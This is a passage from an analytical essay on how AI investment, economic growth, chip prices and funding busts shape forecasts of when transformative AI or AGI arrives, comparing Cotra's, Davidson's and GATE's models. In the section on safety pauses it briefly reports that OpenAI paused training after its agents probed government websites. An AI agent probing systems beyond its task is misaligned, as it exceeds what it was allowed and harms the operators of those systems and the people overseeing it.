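However strongly investment responds to revenue and capability, a training run can't cost more than an economy is able and willing to pay. If σ is the largest share of yearly output that could go into one run and *Y* is output, the ceiling is

$$M_{\max} = \sigma \times Y$$

and its growth rate is the growth rate of σ plus that of *Y*. AI could raise σ by persuading governments or investors to commit more of what they have, and it could raise *Y* by making the economy bigger.

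Spending a larger share of output on training can raise the budget much more than economic growth can, and sooner. Going from 0.1% to 1% of output adds 1 order of magnitude (OOM), while doubling output adds only 0.3 OOMs.

| Yearly growth of output | Years to double | Years to add 1 OOM | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 | 78 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 14 | 47 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 7 | 24 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 4 | 13 | 0.08 |
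| 30% | 3 | 9 | 0.11 |

World output has never grown as fast as the rates in the last three rows. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, its fastest doubling on record took 15 years, from 1962 to 1977, or about 4.7% growth a year. Individual countries have grown faster, and Potlogea and Ho compare 12% growth with the best years of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) uses "explosive" only for growth above 30% a year. Even 30% growth would add only about a tenth of the 1.05 OOMs that effective compute has recently gained each year.

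The share of GDP spent on the largest training run could still rise a lot. The most expensive run so far cost about $340 million at 2020 prices, and Cotra's cap of 1% of US GDP is about $250 billion, which leaves room for a 700-fold increase, or 2.9 OOMs. An economy growing at 3% a year would take more than 200 years to grow that much. As long as training costs at least double every year, a developer's budget hardly depends on whether the economy grows by 3% or 6%.

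Once the share of output spent on training stops rising, only growth in output can raise the ceiling. Growth caused by AI can therefore bring the forecast date forward noticeably only if, before that date, developers reach the ceiling and growth far exceeds any on record. Even then the gain is modest, since five years of 20% growth would put the ceiling 2.1 times higher than five years of 3% growth. On recent trends, effective compute grows that much (0.33 OOMs) in about four months. It would take 15 months at the slower pace in Cotra's model after spending reaches its ceiling, so this feedback from AI to growth to budgets matters more if chips and algorithms improve slowly.

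The effect of growth also depends on what kind of AI a model forecasts. Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster, so growth that fast comes too late to affect her date, and only growth from weaker AI could bring that date forward. Davidson forecasts AGI, and in his model growth speeds up while AI goes from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, which takes 3.6 years in his median estimate. If output grew by 20% a year throughout that period, the ceiling would end up 0.24 OOMs higher than with 3% growth, which is about 6% of his effective FLOP gap of 4 OOMs.

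### How each model ties spending to output

In the biological anchors model, GDP grows by 3% a year regardless of what AI can do. The ceiling on training budgets in a given year is therefore the same whether AI is close to transformative or AI research stalled in 2025.

Davidson multiplies a share of GWP by the GWP that his model calculates at each step. Faster growth therefore raises chip spending from the start, even before that spending reaches his ceiling of 10% of GWP. He caps hardware research separately, at 3% of GWP, so growth raises that limit too.

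The tasks AI can't do limit how much it can raise output. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a simple calculation for AI that does 20% of cognitive tasks. If the people who did those tasks spread out over the other 80%, each remaining task gets 25% more labour, and output rises by 25% once the capital stock catches up. That adds 0.1 OOMs to the ceiling. In Davidson's growth model, even unlimited cognitive labour would only raise output about fourfold, or 0.6 OOMs, without more physical capital or better technology.

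Davidson's argument for the 10% figure suggests that AI would affect the share of output spent on AI more than it would affect output itself. He started from the share of output that goes to wages, because users might pay a similar amount for chips if AI did the same work. That reasoning links AI's share to automation, but his model keeps the cap on that share fixed, so it leaves out what could be the larger effect.

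In *GATE*, only total output limits AI spending, and a planner divides that output between AI, other investment and consumption. The planner starts by spending 24% of GWP on AI, so the share could quadruple only if nobody consumed anything. Later increases therefore have to come almost entirely from growth, whereas real developers can still raise spending mainly by taking a larger share of output. Growth speeds up early in the model, passing 30% a year once AI does 50% to 70% of tasks, according to Potlogea and Ho. Even with all of the model's optional restraints switched on, growth became explosive around full automation.

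### Whose output counts

Cotra used the largest national economy because her comparisons, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, were national projects. World output is about four times US output, so setting the ceiling at 1% of world output would raise it by 0.6 OOMs, the same increase as 47 years of growth at 3%. In the simplified version of her schedule, spending would then reach the ceiling four to six years later.

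The argument for using world output is that AI developers sell and raise money in many countries, so their revenue and funding depend more on the world economy than on any one country's. But countries cooperate with each other much less than people within one country do, so a single project could probably gather a smaller share of world output than of national output. Using world output and lowering the share to 0.25% gives the same ceiling as Cotra's.

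Individual companies, rather than whole economies, pay for training runs. A company has far fewer resources than a country, but it can put a larger fraction of them into one project because it has no pensions or army to fund. A more careful estimate of the ceiling would start from the value a transformative model would create, then work out how much of it the developer could keep and how much a rational company would invest as a result. A company might spend more than that if its owners wanted the technology for reasons other than profit. But it would more likely spend less, because AI on this scale could be more profitable than anything before it, and lenders may not advance as much money as those profits would justify.

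Recent spending supports using world output, rather than American output, as the base. AI capital expenditure is approaching $1 trillion a year, which is under 1% of world output but more than 3% of American output, compared with an average of 0.9% for Apollo. This shows that private investors can collectively spend well above Apollo's share without a government programme. It doesn't show that a single training run could cost as much, because the AI figure covers a whole industry and Apollo was one project.

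The choice between US and world output also affects how quickly the ceiling rises. If AI mostly benefited the United States, where the developers are, and the US grew by 13% a year while the rest of the world grew by 5%, a ceiling based on US output would gain 0.53 OOMs in ten years, compared with 0.32 for one based on world output.

### When automating research makes growth explosive

Davidson has since written a more general account of these loops with the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. Their working paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (May 2026), derives a condition for growth to become explosive. Here "explosive" means that the growth rate keeps rising, so that output in the model goes to infinity at a finite date, which they call a singularity. This is a different test from growth of 30% a year.

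The paper starts from a semi-endogenous growth model, in which ideas get harder to find and steady progress needs ever more researchers. As long as all researchers are human, the size of the population limits growth. AI removes this limit because an economy can use its output to build more AI workers. The paper describes two loops. In the technological loop, research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, as when better algorithms help design better chips. In the economic loop, higher output funds more research.

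The condition depends on labour's share of income, on how quickly returns diminish in each field of research, and on the share of tasks that AI has automated. A simplified version shows how these combine. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the tasks in every sector, the human workforce stays the same size, and spending on compute is a constant share of output. Now raise effective compute by 1%:

- Every sector gets *f*% more labour.
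- If 1% more research raises algorithmic efficiency by *r<sub>S</sub>*% and FLOP per dollar by *r<sub>H</sub>*%, these rise by *f* × *r<sub>S</sub>*% and *f* × *r<sub>H</sub>*%.
- Output rises by *f*% once capital has caught up, and by a further *f* × *r<sub>A</sub>*/λ% because of research into general productivity. Here *r<sub>A</sub>* is the return to that research and λ is labour's share of income.
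- Spending on compute rises in proportion to output.

All of these gains come back as more effective compute. Growth explodes if they add up to more than the original 1%:

$$f\left(r_S + r_H + 1 + \frac{r_A}{\lambda}\right) > 1$$

The terms *r<sub>S</sub>* and *r<sub>H</sub>* represent the technological loop, and the other terms represent the economic loop. Davidson's earlier model had returns of 1.25 for software and 5.2 for hardware. With those values, an assumed 0.3 for general productivity and a labour share of 65%, the bracket is 6.45 + 1.46, or about 7.9, and growth becomes explosive when AI does about 13% of tasks.

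That matches the threshold in the paper's own calibration, which Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers. They also find that automating 8% of tasks is enough to double long-run growth. The effect rises so steeply because, as in the loop formula for investment, each gain produces further gains, and the total grows fastest close to the threshold.

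In the simplified version, the economic loop provides only about 18% of the total strength. Without the technological loop, AI would have to do 68% of tasks before growth exploded. Davidson and colleagues write that automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production. The simplified version gives a ratio of about five, but in both cases most of the effect comes from better technology rather than from a larger economy paying for more chips.

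The paper's most dramatic result is a singularity within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of tasks everywhere else. Under the simplified condition, software research contributes 1.25 to the total, which is already above the threshold of 1. The other sectors add 0.33, and the economic loop accounts for only 0.07 of that. That loop could still push the total over the threshold if the return to software research were slightly below 1.

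These thresholds are a limited guide to forecast dates for two reasons. First, the 13% figure assumes that the tasks AI can't do never hold back the rest. With such bottlenecks, each additional AI worker adds less output, and growth caused by AI fades. Davidson and colleagues consider bottlenecks important, but they show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Second, when the loops are only just strong enough, output may take many decades to go to infinity.

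The economic loop also assumes, at least in the simplified version, that spending is a constant share of output, *Y*, so it represents only the growth of *Y*. The world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, while world output has grown by a few per cent a year. Nearly all of the recent increase in compute has therefore come from a rising share of output and better chips, which the economic loop leaves out.

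### Economists who expect little growth

Most economists who have estimated AI's effect on growth expect much less than this. The table, based on figures Cunningham collected, shows how much higher the ceiling would be after ten years than if output had grown by 3% a year without AI.

| Forecast | Effect of AI | Change in the ceiling | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | Productivity up to 0.7% higher after ten years | 1.007 times | 0.003 |
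| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | Output 1.5% higher by 2035 | 1.015 times | 0.006 |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | World output 7% higher after ten years | 1.07 times | 0.03 |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) | 2.8 points of extra growth a year | 1.3 times | 0.12 |
| Korinek and Suh (2024), with full automation within 20 years | Growth of 18% a year | 3.9 times | 0.6 |
| *GATE* (2025) | Growth of 30% a year | 10 times | 1.0 |

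Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity is one of the low ones. He assumed that AI could affect 20% of American tasks and that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. If automation saves 27% of the labour cost of those tasks, and labour is a little over half of all costs, productivity rises by about 0.7% over the ten years.

Estimates like this assume that AI stays limited to a small part of the economy. Transformative AI then doesn't arrive within the decade, so there is no arrival in that period for a nearly flat ceiling to delay. These estimates are therefore better evidence about when transformative AI will arrive than about how strong the feedback loop would be if AI kept improving.

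Slow adoption is a more serious objection, because it would apply to very capable AI as well. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments and finds explosive growth plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but doesn't support high confidence in it. Regulation, physical bottlenecks and the pace of automation could all hold growth back. The *Takeoff speeds report* also warns that economic effects may only appear long after AI has the abilities that cause them. If output lags behind capability by several years, the ceiling rises after the forecast date. Davidson doesn't expect long delays in AI research and chip manufacturing, so the technological loop could run while slow adoption elsewhere was still holding back the economic one.

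The available data can't yet settle the disagreement. In *From AI investment to GDP growth*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) compare the modest gains Acemoglu estimates with the results of Davidson and his co-authors, and conclude that it is too early for a definitive assessment of the long-run effects.

### Whether more money buys more chips

A higher spending ceiling lets developers meet a larger FLOP requirement only if the extra money buys more compute. If an AI boom doubled chip prices, it would cancel out the effect of almost four years of 20% growth. Davidson's model holds chip prices constant, although the *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that heavy demand could raise them by an amount that depends on how quickly manufacturers can expand.

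Extra spending is more likely to raise prices instead of buying more compute when the whole economy grows than when one developer raises its share. A single developer can outbid other customers for existing chips, but if every buyer has 20% more to spend, the extra chips have to come from new factories. If 1% more spending buys only 0.3% more compute, as in a sudden surge under *GATE*'s cost formula, 20% growth would add 0.024 OOMs of compute a year, instead of 0.08 at constant prices.

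Spending on AI chips has grown roughly 2.2-fold a year since 2022. The number of AI chips produced has been doubling about every year, according to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The stock of compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year because each chip does more. Compute has grown faster than spending, which suggests that higher prices have not absorbed most of the money.

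This record may not continue, since some of the extra AI chips came from manufacturers switching production away from other chips. They have less production left to switch as AI takes up more of the industry's capacity, and a new factory takes roughly two to five years to build. Growth that lasted a decade would give manufacturers time to expand, but a burst of growth in the last two or three years before AGI would probably raise chip prices more than supply.

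High prices would also make research into better chips more attractive. Davidson points out that a developer planning to spend $1 trillion on a training run would gain from spending $500 billion on research if that doubled FLOP per dollar. The semiconductor industry spent about $70 billion a year on research when he wrote, so research spending had plenty of room to grow. But in his model, faster-growing research budgets take more than ten years to have their full effect.

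## What happens to spending when returns disappoint

If investment responds to what AI can do or earn, a bad year for AI should lead to smaller budgets. Most timeline models can't produce a fall in spending. In Cotra's schedule, the budget for the largest run is the smaller of two amounts that both rise every year, so it never falls.

In Davidson's model, wake-up is permanent. It happens when the share of tasks that AI could readily do passes 6%, and AI doesn't lose abilities, so the share never falls back below that threshold. Even if investors did lose faith, chip spending would keep growing, at its pre-wake-up rate of about 12% a year instead of 22%.

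A fixed elasticity has a similar limitation. If spending rises by 0.3% for every 1% rise in effective compute, slower progress only slows the growth of spending. Spending would fall only if effective compute fell, and researchers keep the algorithms they have discovered. The AI Futures Model takes its compute path as an input, so it includes a bust only if the modeller enters one.

Spending can fall sharply in a model that bases it on expected returns, because companies buy chips partly to replace old ones. A company that spends $25 billion a year to maintain $100 billion of compute would spend only $15 billion, or 40% less, in a year when it wanted to reduce its compute by 10%.

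The planner in *GATE* follows a rule of this kind, but in the baseline version it has perfect foresight, so returns never fall short of its expectations. An optional setting removes that foresight.

### How the planner learns

With the uncertainty option switched on, the planner doesn't know how much of the economy AI will be able to automate. It considers several possible maps from compute to the share of tasks automated. All of them follow the same line at first. If *f*(*C*) is the true share at compute *C*, then map *i* is

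$$f_i(C) = \min\left(f(C),\ \zeta_i\right)$$

AI automates tasks on schedule until it reaches the ceiling ζ<sub>*i*</sub>, and then gets stuck there however much compute the planner adds. The user chooses the ceilings and the probability of each map, and one map must have a ceiling of 100%. The planner then picks the plan *x* that gives the best average result:

$$\max_x \sum_i G(f_i)\,U(x, f_i)$$

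Here *G* is the probability of a map and *U* is household welfare under that plan if the map is true. When AI passes a ceiling, the planner drops that map and scales up the probabilities of the maps that still fit the evidence:

$$G_t(f_i) = \frac{G(f_i)}{\sum_{j\ \text{still possible}} G(f_j)}$$

It then chooses all its investments again.

Suppose there are four equally likely maps, with ceilings of 30%, 50%, 70% and 100% of tasks, so the planner starts with a 25% probability of full automation. With the default settings, that probability rises to 33% when AI passes the 30% ceiling at about 10<sup>31.9</sup> FLOP, to 50% at 10<sup>33.2</sup> and to 100% at 10<sup>34.5</sup>. The planner's estimate doesn't change between those points, even as AI goes from automating 31% of tasks to 49%, whereas real investors react to much smaller surprises.

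*GATE* gives two reasons why uncertainty lowers or delays investment. Households dislike risk to their consumption, and the planner has to allow for the possibility that a lot of compute will bring little automation. Uncertainty also gives the planner a reason to spend more, because the planner takes future learning into account and a larger training run reveals sooner how much automation compute will bring.

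The option requires the true map to reach full automation, so evidence in a simulation can only rule out pessimistic maps. Epoch AI chose this restriction because it was mainly interested in the transition to AI that can do everything. *GATE* mentions disappointments as something users can explore, but the planner never finds out that AI has stalled.

Applying the same updating rule to a world where AI stalls gives an idea of what the simulations leave out. Suppose the planner owns $100 billion of chips and considers two maps equally likely. On the optimistic map, AI eventually does every task, and on the pessimistic one, it stops at 30% of tasks. An extra dollar of chips is worth $14 to the planner if the optimistic map is true and $2 if the pessimistic one is, so its expected value is $8.

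Under the model's default cost formula, a planner that adds a fraction *x* to its chips in one year pays (1 + 2*x*)<sup>3</sup> times the ordinary price for the last chip. It stops buying when that chip costs 8 times the ordinary price, which happens at *x* = 0.5. A planner that starts with $100 billion of chips therefore spends $188 billion on new chips that would ordinarily cost $50 billion. After 30% of the old stock wears out, it owns $120 billion of chips at ordinary prices.

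Developers then finish a model with a reach of 10<sup>32.6</sup> FLOP. It should do about 40% of tasks on the optimistic map and 30% on the pessimistic one.

| What the planner now believes | Value of an extra dollar of chips | Spending in year 2 | Chips at the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both maps equally likely (no new model) | $8 | $225 billion | $144 billion |
| Optimistic map is true | $14 | $491 billion | $169 billion |
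| Pessimistic map is true | $2 | $23 billion | $100 billion |

If the model does only 30% of tasks, spending falls by 88% from the year before, and new chips no longer make up for wear. Investors probably wouldn't react this strongly. The planner measures the share of tasks exactly and treats one result as proof, while an investor would wonder whether the training run had gone wrong. But a modest loss of confidence is enough to reduce spending, which is lower in year 2 than in year 1 if the planner's confidence in the optimistic map drops from 50% to below 42%.

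The option covers only uncertainty about what AI can do, so the planner never learns that customers will pay less than expected or that lenders want a higher interest rate.

### A boom that needs investors to agree

In Caballero's model of speculative growth, spending can collapse without any bad news about AI. The return on capital normally falls as companies build more, but it stays level while AI is taking over workers' tasks. The return that investors require keeps falling, because the owners of capital get richer and save more. For some parameter values, the two returns are equal at three levels of capital. The economy can settle at the lowest level, where companies don't use AI, or at the highest, where they use as much of it as they can. The middle level is unstable.

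Valuations have to jump before the economy can move from the low level to the high one. Interest rates will fall enough to justify those valuations only if the economy builds the capital, and it will do that only if investors in general pay high prices, so no single investor can cause the move.

Because the boom depends on investors' confidence, it can also reverse. If enough investors lose confidence, valuations drop and companies build less. The savings that would have lowered interest rates then never appear, and the pessimists turn out to be right. Caballero lists bad news about AI, a financial shock and a change of mood as possible triggers.

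In his investment equation, capital grows at ψ ln *q* − δ, where *q* is the ratio of capital's market value to its replacement cost and δ is the rate of wear. Suppose, for illustration, that ψ is 1 and δ is 25% a year. When *q* is 1.65, companies buy new capital equal to 50% of the stock each year, and the stock grows by 25%. A 22% fall in valuations halves those purchases and stops growth. If valuations instead fall 39%, companies buy nothing and the stock shrinks by 25% a year.

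After a pure loss of confidence, the high level of capital is still possible, and optimism could in principle return. But no amount of confidence can sustain the boom if capital becomes obsolete much faster, finance becomes much more expensive, AI turns out to be a much poorer substitute for workers than investors hoped, or government deficits absorb too much of the savings that would have paid for AI. Caballero calls the paper a "possibility argument" and doesn't claim that the AI boom of 2026 fits it. The boom path also exists only if expanding capital is neither too cheap nor too costly. In a timeline model, two forecasts with identical assumptions about technology could need very different spending paths.

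### Debt, default and data centres that keep running

None of these models includes companies that borrow and go bankrupt. The planner in *GATE* funds its spending from the world's output and has no debt. Caballero includes a higher cost of borrowing, but he sets its value himself, so one company's default doesn't raise the cost for the next.

Falling returns hurt a company more if it borrowed to buy its compute. Suppose a company owns $10 billion of compute that earns $4 billion a year after electricity and staff, and that a quarter of it wears out each year. If falling rents cut those earnings by 30%, the company is left with $2.8 billion, which still covers the $2.5 billion of wear. But if it borrowed $9 billion at 7.5% and has to repay the principal in equal parts over four years, it owes $2.9 billion in the first year and can't pay that from its earnings.

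When a data centre's owner defaults, the lender or a new buyer will keep renting out its chips as long as the rent is higher than the cost of running them. Developers who still have money might be able to train more cheaply. A bust therefore affects the supply of compute mostly by reducing how many data centres are built afterwards.

Lenders tend to react together because they see the same defaults and falling rents. A company that is paying its bills can lose access to credit because a similar company failed. Timeline models that derive each year's spending from that year's AI leave out this contagion.

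The stock of compute also shrinks quickly if owners don't replace what wears out. If 25% to 30% wears out each year, half is gone in two to three years. Railway lines and optical fibre, by contrast, stayed useful for decades after the companies that built them failed. Carpinelli and colleagues see these short reinvestment cycles, together with uncertain demand for AI, as a medium-term risk to the wider economy.

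### How far earlier booms fell

Caballero cites Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates that investment in American railways averaged 2.4% of GDP a year during their expansion, and investment in telecommunications and fibre averaged 0.8%. Planned investment in American data centres, including their power supply and equipment, would average about 2.8% from 2026 to 2032.

After a financial panic in 1873, American railway construction fell by almost 80%, from about 7,500 miles of new track in 1872 to about 1,600 in 1875. By the early 1880s, railway companies were building more than before the panic. American telecommunications companies cut their capital spending by roughly half between 2000 and 2003, and it had not returned to its peak by the end of that decade. Two cases are too few to show how large a typical bust is, but they suggest that a fall of 50% to 80% in three years is possible even when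 the technology goes on to succeed.

A fall that deep would slow the growth of the compute stock without reversing it. Suppose spending on chips doubles every year, each dollar buys 1.35 times as many FLOP as the year before, and a quarter of the stock wears out each year. The table shows how much the stock grows over the next three years.

| Spending over the three years | Growth in the stock of compute |
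|---|---|
| Keeps doubling every year | 20-fold |
| Falls by half | 2.4-fold |
| Falls by almost 80% | 1.5-fold, with almost no growth in the third year |

Compute keeps growing because the last purchases of the boom were so large and newer chips are better. Prices would probably also drop, so the remaining money would buy somewhat more compute.

### AI funding up to December 2026

In the autumn of 2026 lenders became much more selective, but the largest companies didn't cut their spending plans. *The debt-fueled AI boom is cracking* (Mills, 2026) reports that companies issued $23 billion of AI-related debt worldwide in September, down from $113 billion in June. About $18 billion of bank loans for an Oracle data centre campus had become stressed, and JPMorgan was tightening credit.

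Reuters' *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* measured how much more interest the market demanded from AI companies, compared with safe benchmark bonds, than three months earlier:

| Borrower | Median rise in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 |
| Data centre projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| CoreWeave (unsecured bonds) | 5.57 |

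The tenant also matters. The figure rose by 0.61 points for a data centre company that leases to Amazon and by 2.90 points for one that leases to CoreWeave.

CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, now faces yields of around 17.5% on unsecured bonds. It can still borrow against Nvidia chips at 7% to 7.5%, and that loan should cover more than 90% of the spending it is meant to fund. If a quarter of its chips wear out each year, each dollar spent on compute has to earn 32.5 cents a year to cover wear and interest at 7.5%, or 42.5 cents at 17.5%. Expensive borrowing can therefore rule out projects that customers would have paid for.

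The companies under the most pressure account for a small part of total spending. By Wachter and Wachter's estimates, CoreWeave, three similar companies and xAI together spent a tenth as much in 2025 as the five big cloud companies. The big companies have also kept borrowing. By Reuters' count, they had sold $279 billion of bonds in 2026 by early December, up from $218 billion at the end of September. If the two counts cover the same companies, monthly borrowing rose from about $24 billion to about $30 billion after the selloff began.

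Shareholders have been less patient. Finance.ua reports that the four largest data centre operators lost nearly $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter results. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026), and fell below the $83 offering price within a week. Anthropic keeps the money it raised, but a lower share price makes selling more shares less attractive. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that the cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave had reached record levels.

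In a November survey by Bank of America, described in Kommersant's *Долги растут не по уму* (2026), 52% of fund managers thought at least one of the largest technology companies would reduce its capex within six months, up from 30% a month earlier. Only 16% wanted companies to invest more.

Companies still plan to raise spending. Alphabet expects its capex to exceed $300 billion in 2027, up from about $200 billion in 2026, according to udn's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). Alphabet would find it hard to cut back quickly because it has $924 billion in purchase commitments. According to udn's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), Oracle expects its capex to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, but it presents the decline as the planned end of a building programme.

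Capex growth may be slowing. Fitzgerald counts more than $515 billion of capex at the four largest companies in the first nine months of 2026, against full-year plans of $720 billion to $740 billion. That leaves at most $225 billion for the fourth quarter, 7% more than in the third quarter, when capex rose 22%. Late deliveries at Microsoft explain some of the slowdown.

The most pessimistic forecast Mills cites comes from the research firm Gartner, which expects AI providers to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn at most $3.6 trillion in related revenue over the same period. The comparison exaggerates the shortfall, since data centres that open in 2029 or 2030 will earn most of their revenue later. But their chips won't last long, so the revenue has to come soon.

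In Caballero's model, interest rates stay high early in a boom, so expensive borrowing doesn't by itself show that the boom is ending. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) notes that long-term US government bond yields rose to levels not seen since 2002 and that the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate for the first time since 2023. A rise in the extra interest that lenders demand from AI companies in particular is more worrying, because it is one of the changes that can remove the high level of capital. The model isn't calibrated well enough to estimate how large a rise would do so.

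### Telling a lack of money from a safety pause or a shortage

AI development can also slow for reasons unrelated to returns. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. OpenAI stopped these runs because of safety problems. A developer that pauses training this way still has its chips and can use them to serve customers.

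A pause like this delays training by roughly its own length, or less if new chips arrive in the meantime. It could become a financial problem if it lasted long enough for investors to doubt that the chips would earn back their cost. When Anthropic's chief executive called in September for slower AI development, AI and chip shares fell worldwide, but Investing News Network reports that chip shares recovered within about a week.

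Shortages can be mistaken for a loss of confidence because they lower reported spending. Late deliveries left Microsoft's third-quarter capex almost $5 billion below its forecast of $50 billion. According to udn, the company said its overall plans had not changed, and its cloud revenue was still growing quickly. A modeller who looked only at capex might conclude that Microsoft was responding to poor returns.

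Shortages can also raise spending. Microsoft expects higher memory and storage costs to add to its capex in the first half of 2027, and that part of the increase will buy no extra compute.

The three causes should leave different traces:

| Cause | Training runs | Orders for new chips | Price of renting compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors withdraw | Continue at first | Fall | Falls |
| Safety pause | Stop | Continue at first | Falls if developers rent out idle chips |
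| Shortage of chips, memory or power | Continue on existing chips | Continue, but arrive late | Rises |

Physical delays can lead to financial problems. Reuters reports that S&P downgraded Edged Compute's bonds because delays in power transmission mean the data centre it is building in Chicago won't open until 2028. After the Democrats won the midterm elections in November, investors also began to worry that tougher AI regulation and new obstacles to construction would slow data centre building, according to Reuters.

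Each cause belongs in a different part of a timeline model. A financial contraction reduces the money available for future training runs. A shortage reduces the compute that the same money buys, and a safety pause temporarily stops the largest run from growing, even if its budget is unchanged.

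## How much the feedback changes arrival dates

How many years a spending rule adds or removes depends on how far AI still has to go and how quickly chips and algorithms improve. Davidson's best guess for the effective FLOP gap is 4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21, so the number of years needed to close the gap is 9.21 divided by the continuous annual growth rate of effective compute.

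In the biological anchors model, spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each grow at about 28% a year, for a total of 84%. In Davidson's model, the total after wake-up is 153% a year while the largest training run takes a rising share of the world's chips, and 78% once that share stops rising.

| Spending path | Growth in effective compute | Years to close 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, before the ceiling | 84% | 11.0 |
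| Biological anchors, at the ceiling | 59% | 15.6 |
| Wake-up, 2 OOMs of room for the share to rise | 153% | 6.0 |
| Wake-up, 1 OOM of room | 153% for 3 years, then 78% | 8.9 |
| Wake-up, no room | 78% | 11.8 |

Chips and algorithms together improve by 56% a year in both models, so spending causes the whole difference in arrival dates. Wake-up brings arrival forward by two to five years, entirely because the largest training run's share of the world's chips rises. If that share cannot rise, Davidson's path is slightly slower than Cotra's, because world spending on compute grows 22% a year in his model, while the budget for the largest run grows 28% a year in hers.

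### The same gap with recent algorithmic progress

Algorithms have improved much faster than either model assumed. At recent rates, chips and algorithms together improve by about 140% a year, continuously compounded, instead of 56%. The table compares four spending rules at both rates. In the last two rows, *x* is the elasticity of spending with respect to effective compute.

| Spending rule | Years at 56% | Years at 140% |
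|---|---|---|
| No growth | 16.4 | 6.6 |
| Doubles every two years | 10.2 | 5.3 |
| *x* = 0.3 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| *x* = 0.5 | 8.2 | 3.3 |

Fast algorithmic progress shortens every path, so the choice of rule moves the date by fewer years. If *G* is the gap in natural logarithms, the loop formula gives a closing time of

$$T = \frac{G\,(1-x)}{g_H + g_S}$$

Raising *x* by 0.1 saves 1.6 years at the slower speed and about eight months at the faster one.

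The table also shows that feedback can delay the forecast arrival date. With *x* at 0.3, spending that responds to AI gives a date more than a year later than a fixed two-year doubling does when chips and algorithms improve at 56% a year, and eight months earlier when they improve at 140%. The two rules give the same date at about 81%. Replacing Cotra's spending schedule with this feedback in 2020, while keeping her other trends, would have made the forecast later.

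An *x* of 0.5 saves two years compared with the fixed doubling, but it requires spending to quadruple every year. If chip supply is so tight that 1% more money buys only 0.3% more compute, an *x* of 0.5 saves only about six months. The fixed doubling then takes 6.1 years, an *x* of 0.3 takes 6.0 and an *x* of 0.5 takes 5.6.

By comparison, raising only the rate of algorithmic progress in Cotra's model, from 28% a year to threefold a year, cuts the 11 years to 5.5. That saves slightly more time than Davidson's wake-up does with 2 OOMs of room. Davidson's model is similarly sensitive to algorithms. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he estimates that doubling the return to software research from 1.25 to 2.5 would bring AGI forward by about three years.

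All of these figures assume that algorithms improve at the same speed whatever developers spend. If progress depends on compute for experiments, as the compute-slowdown forecast assumes, spending matters more. If training budgets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, as they have since 2016, the gap closes in about four years. Halving that growth rate lengthens the wait to 5.0 years if algorithms are unaffected. If algorithmic efficiency grows 0.95 times as fast as compute, the same slowdown lengthens the wait to 6.4 years, more than doubling the delay.

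### What separates the published dates

The published forecasts seem to show a large effect from feedback:

| Forecast | Event | Spending | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | Fixed schedule | about 2050 |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | Fixed schedule, adjusted by judgement | 2040 |
| Davidson, 2023, main forecast | AGI | Speeds up at wake-up | about 2040 |
| Davidson, 2023, median of simulations | AGI | Speeds up at wake-up | 2045 |
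| Crox, 2025, with newer data | Full automation | Mostly set by hand | about 2030 |

Cotra's second forecast is a reason not to read the table that way. She moved her date ten years earlier for several reasons, only one of which was the prospect that AI would raise spending and speed up research. She also used a lower bar for transformative AI, thought it more plausible that training on short tasks would be enough, and raised her estimate of what a dollar of compute would buy. Her revised date is the same as Davidson's main forecast.

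The two dates for Davidson's model appear to come from different ways of summarising it. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* gives the original prediction as about 2040, which appears to come from a single run with best-guess inputs. The 2045 in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* is the median of a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the number of runs as 10,000. The median result of these runs can differ from the result of a single run with median inputs, particularly when some ranges are lopsided.

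According to the *Monte Carlo analysis*, 89% of draws reach full automation before 2100. It is unclear whether the median of 2045 includes the other 11%. If it doesn't, the median of all the draws is later.

Cotra also dates transformative AI, while Davidson dates AGI. Davidson thinks AGI is harder to build, so he raised Cotra's median requirement from 10<sup>35</sup> to 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP. At the pace of her model, that adds three to four years, which would put a biological anchors date for AGI at about 2053 or 2054. Astral Codex Ten makes this comparison, with the median for AGI moving from 2053 to 2043 in Davidson's version. When both models date AGI, Davidson's changes bring the date forward by 8 to 14 years.

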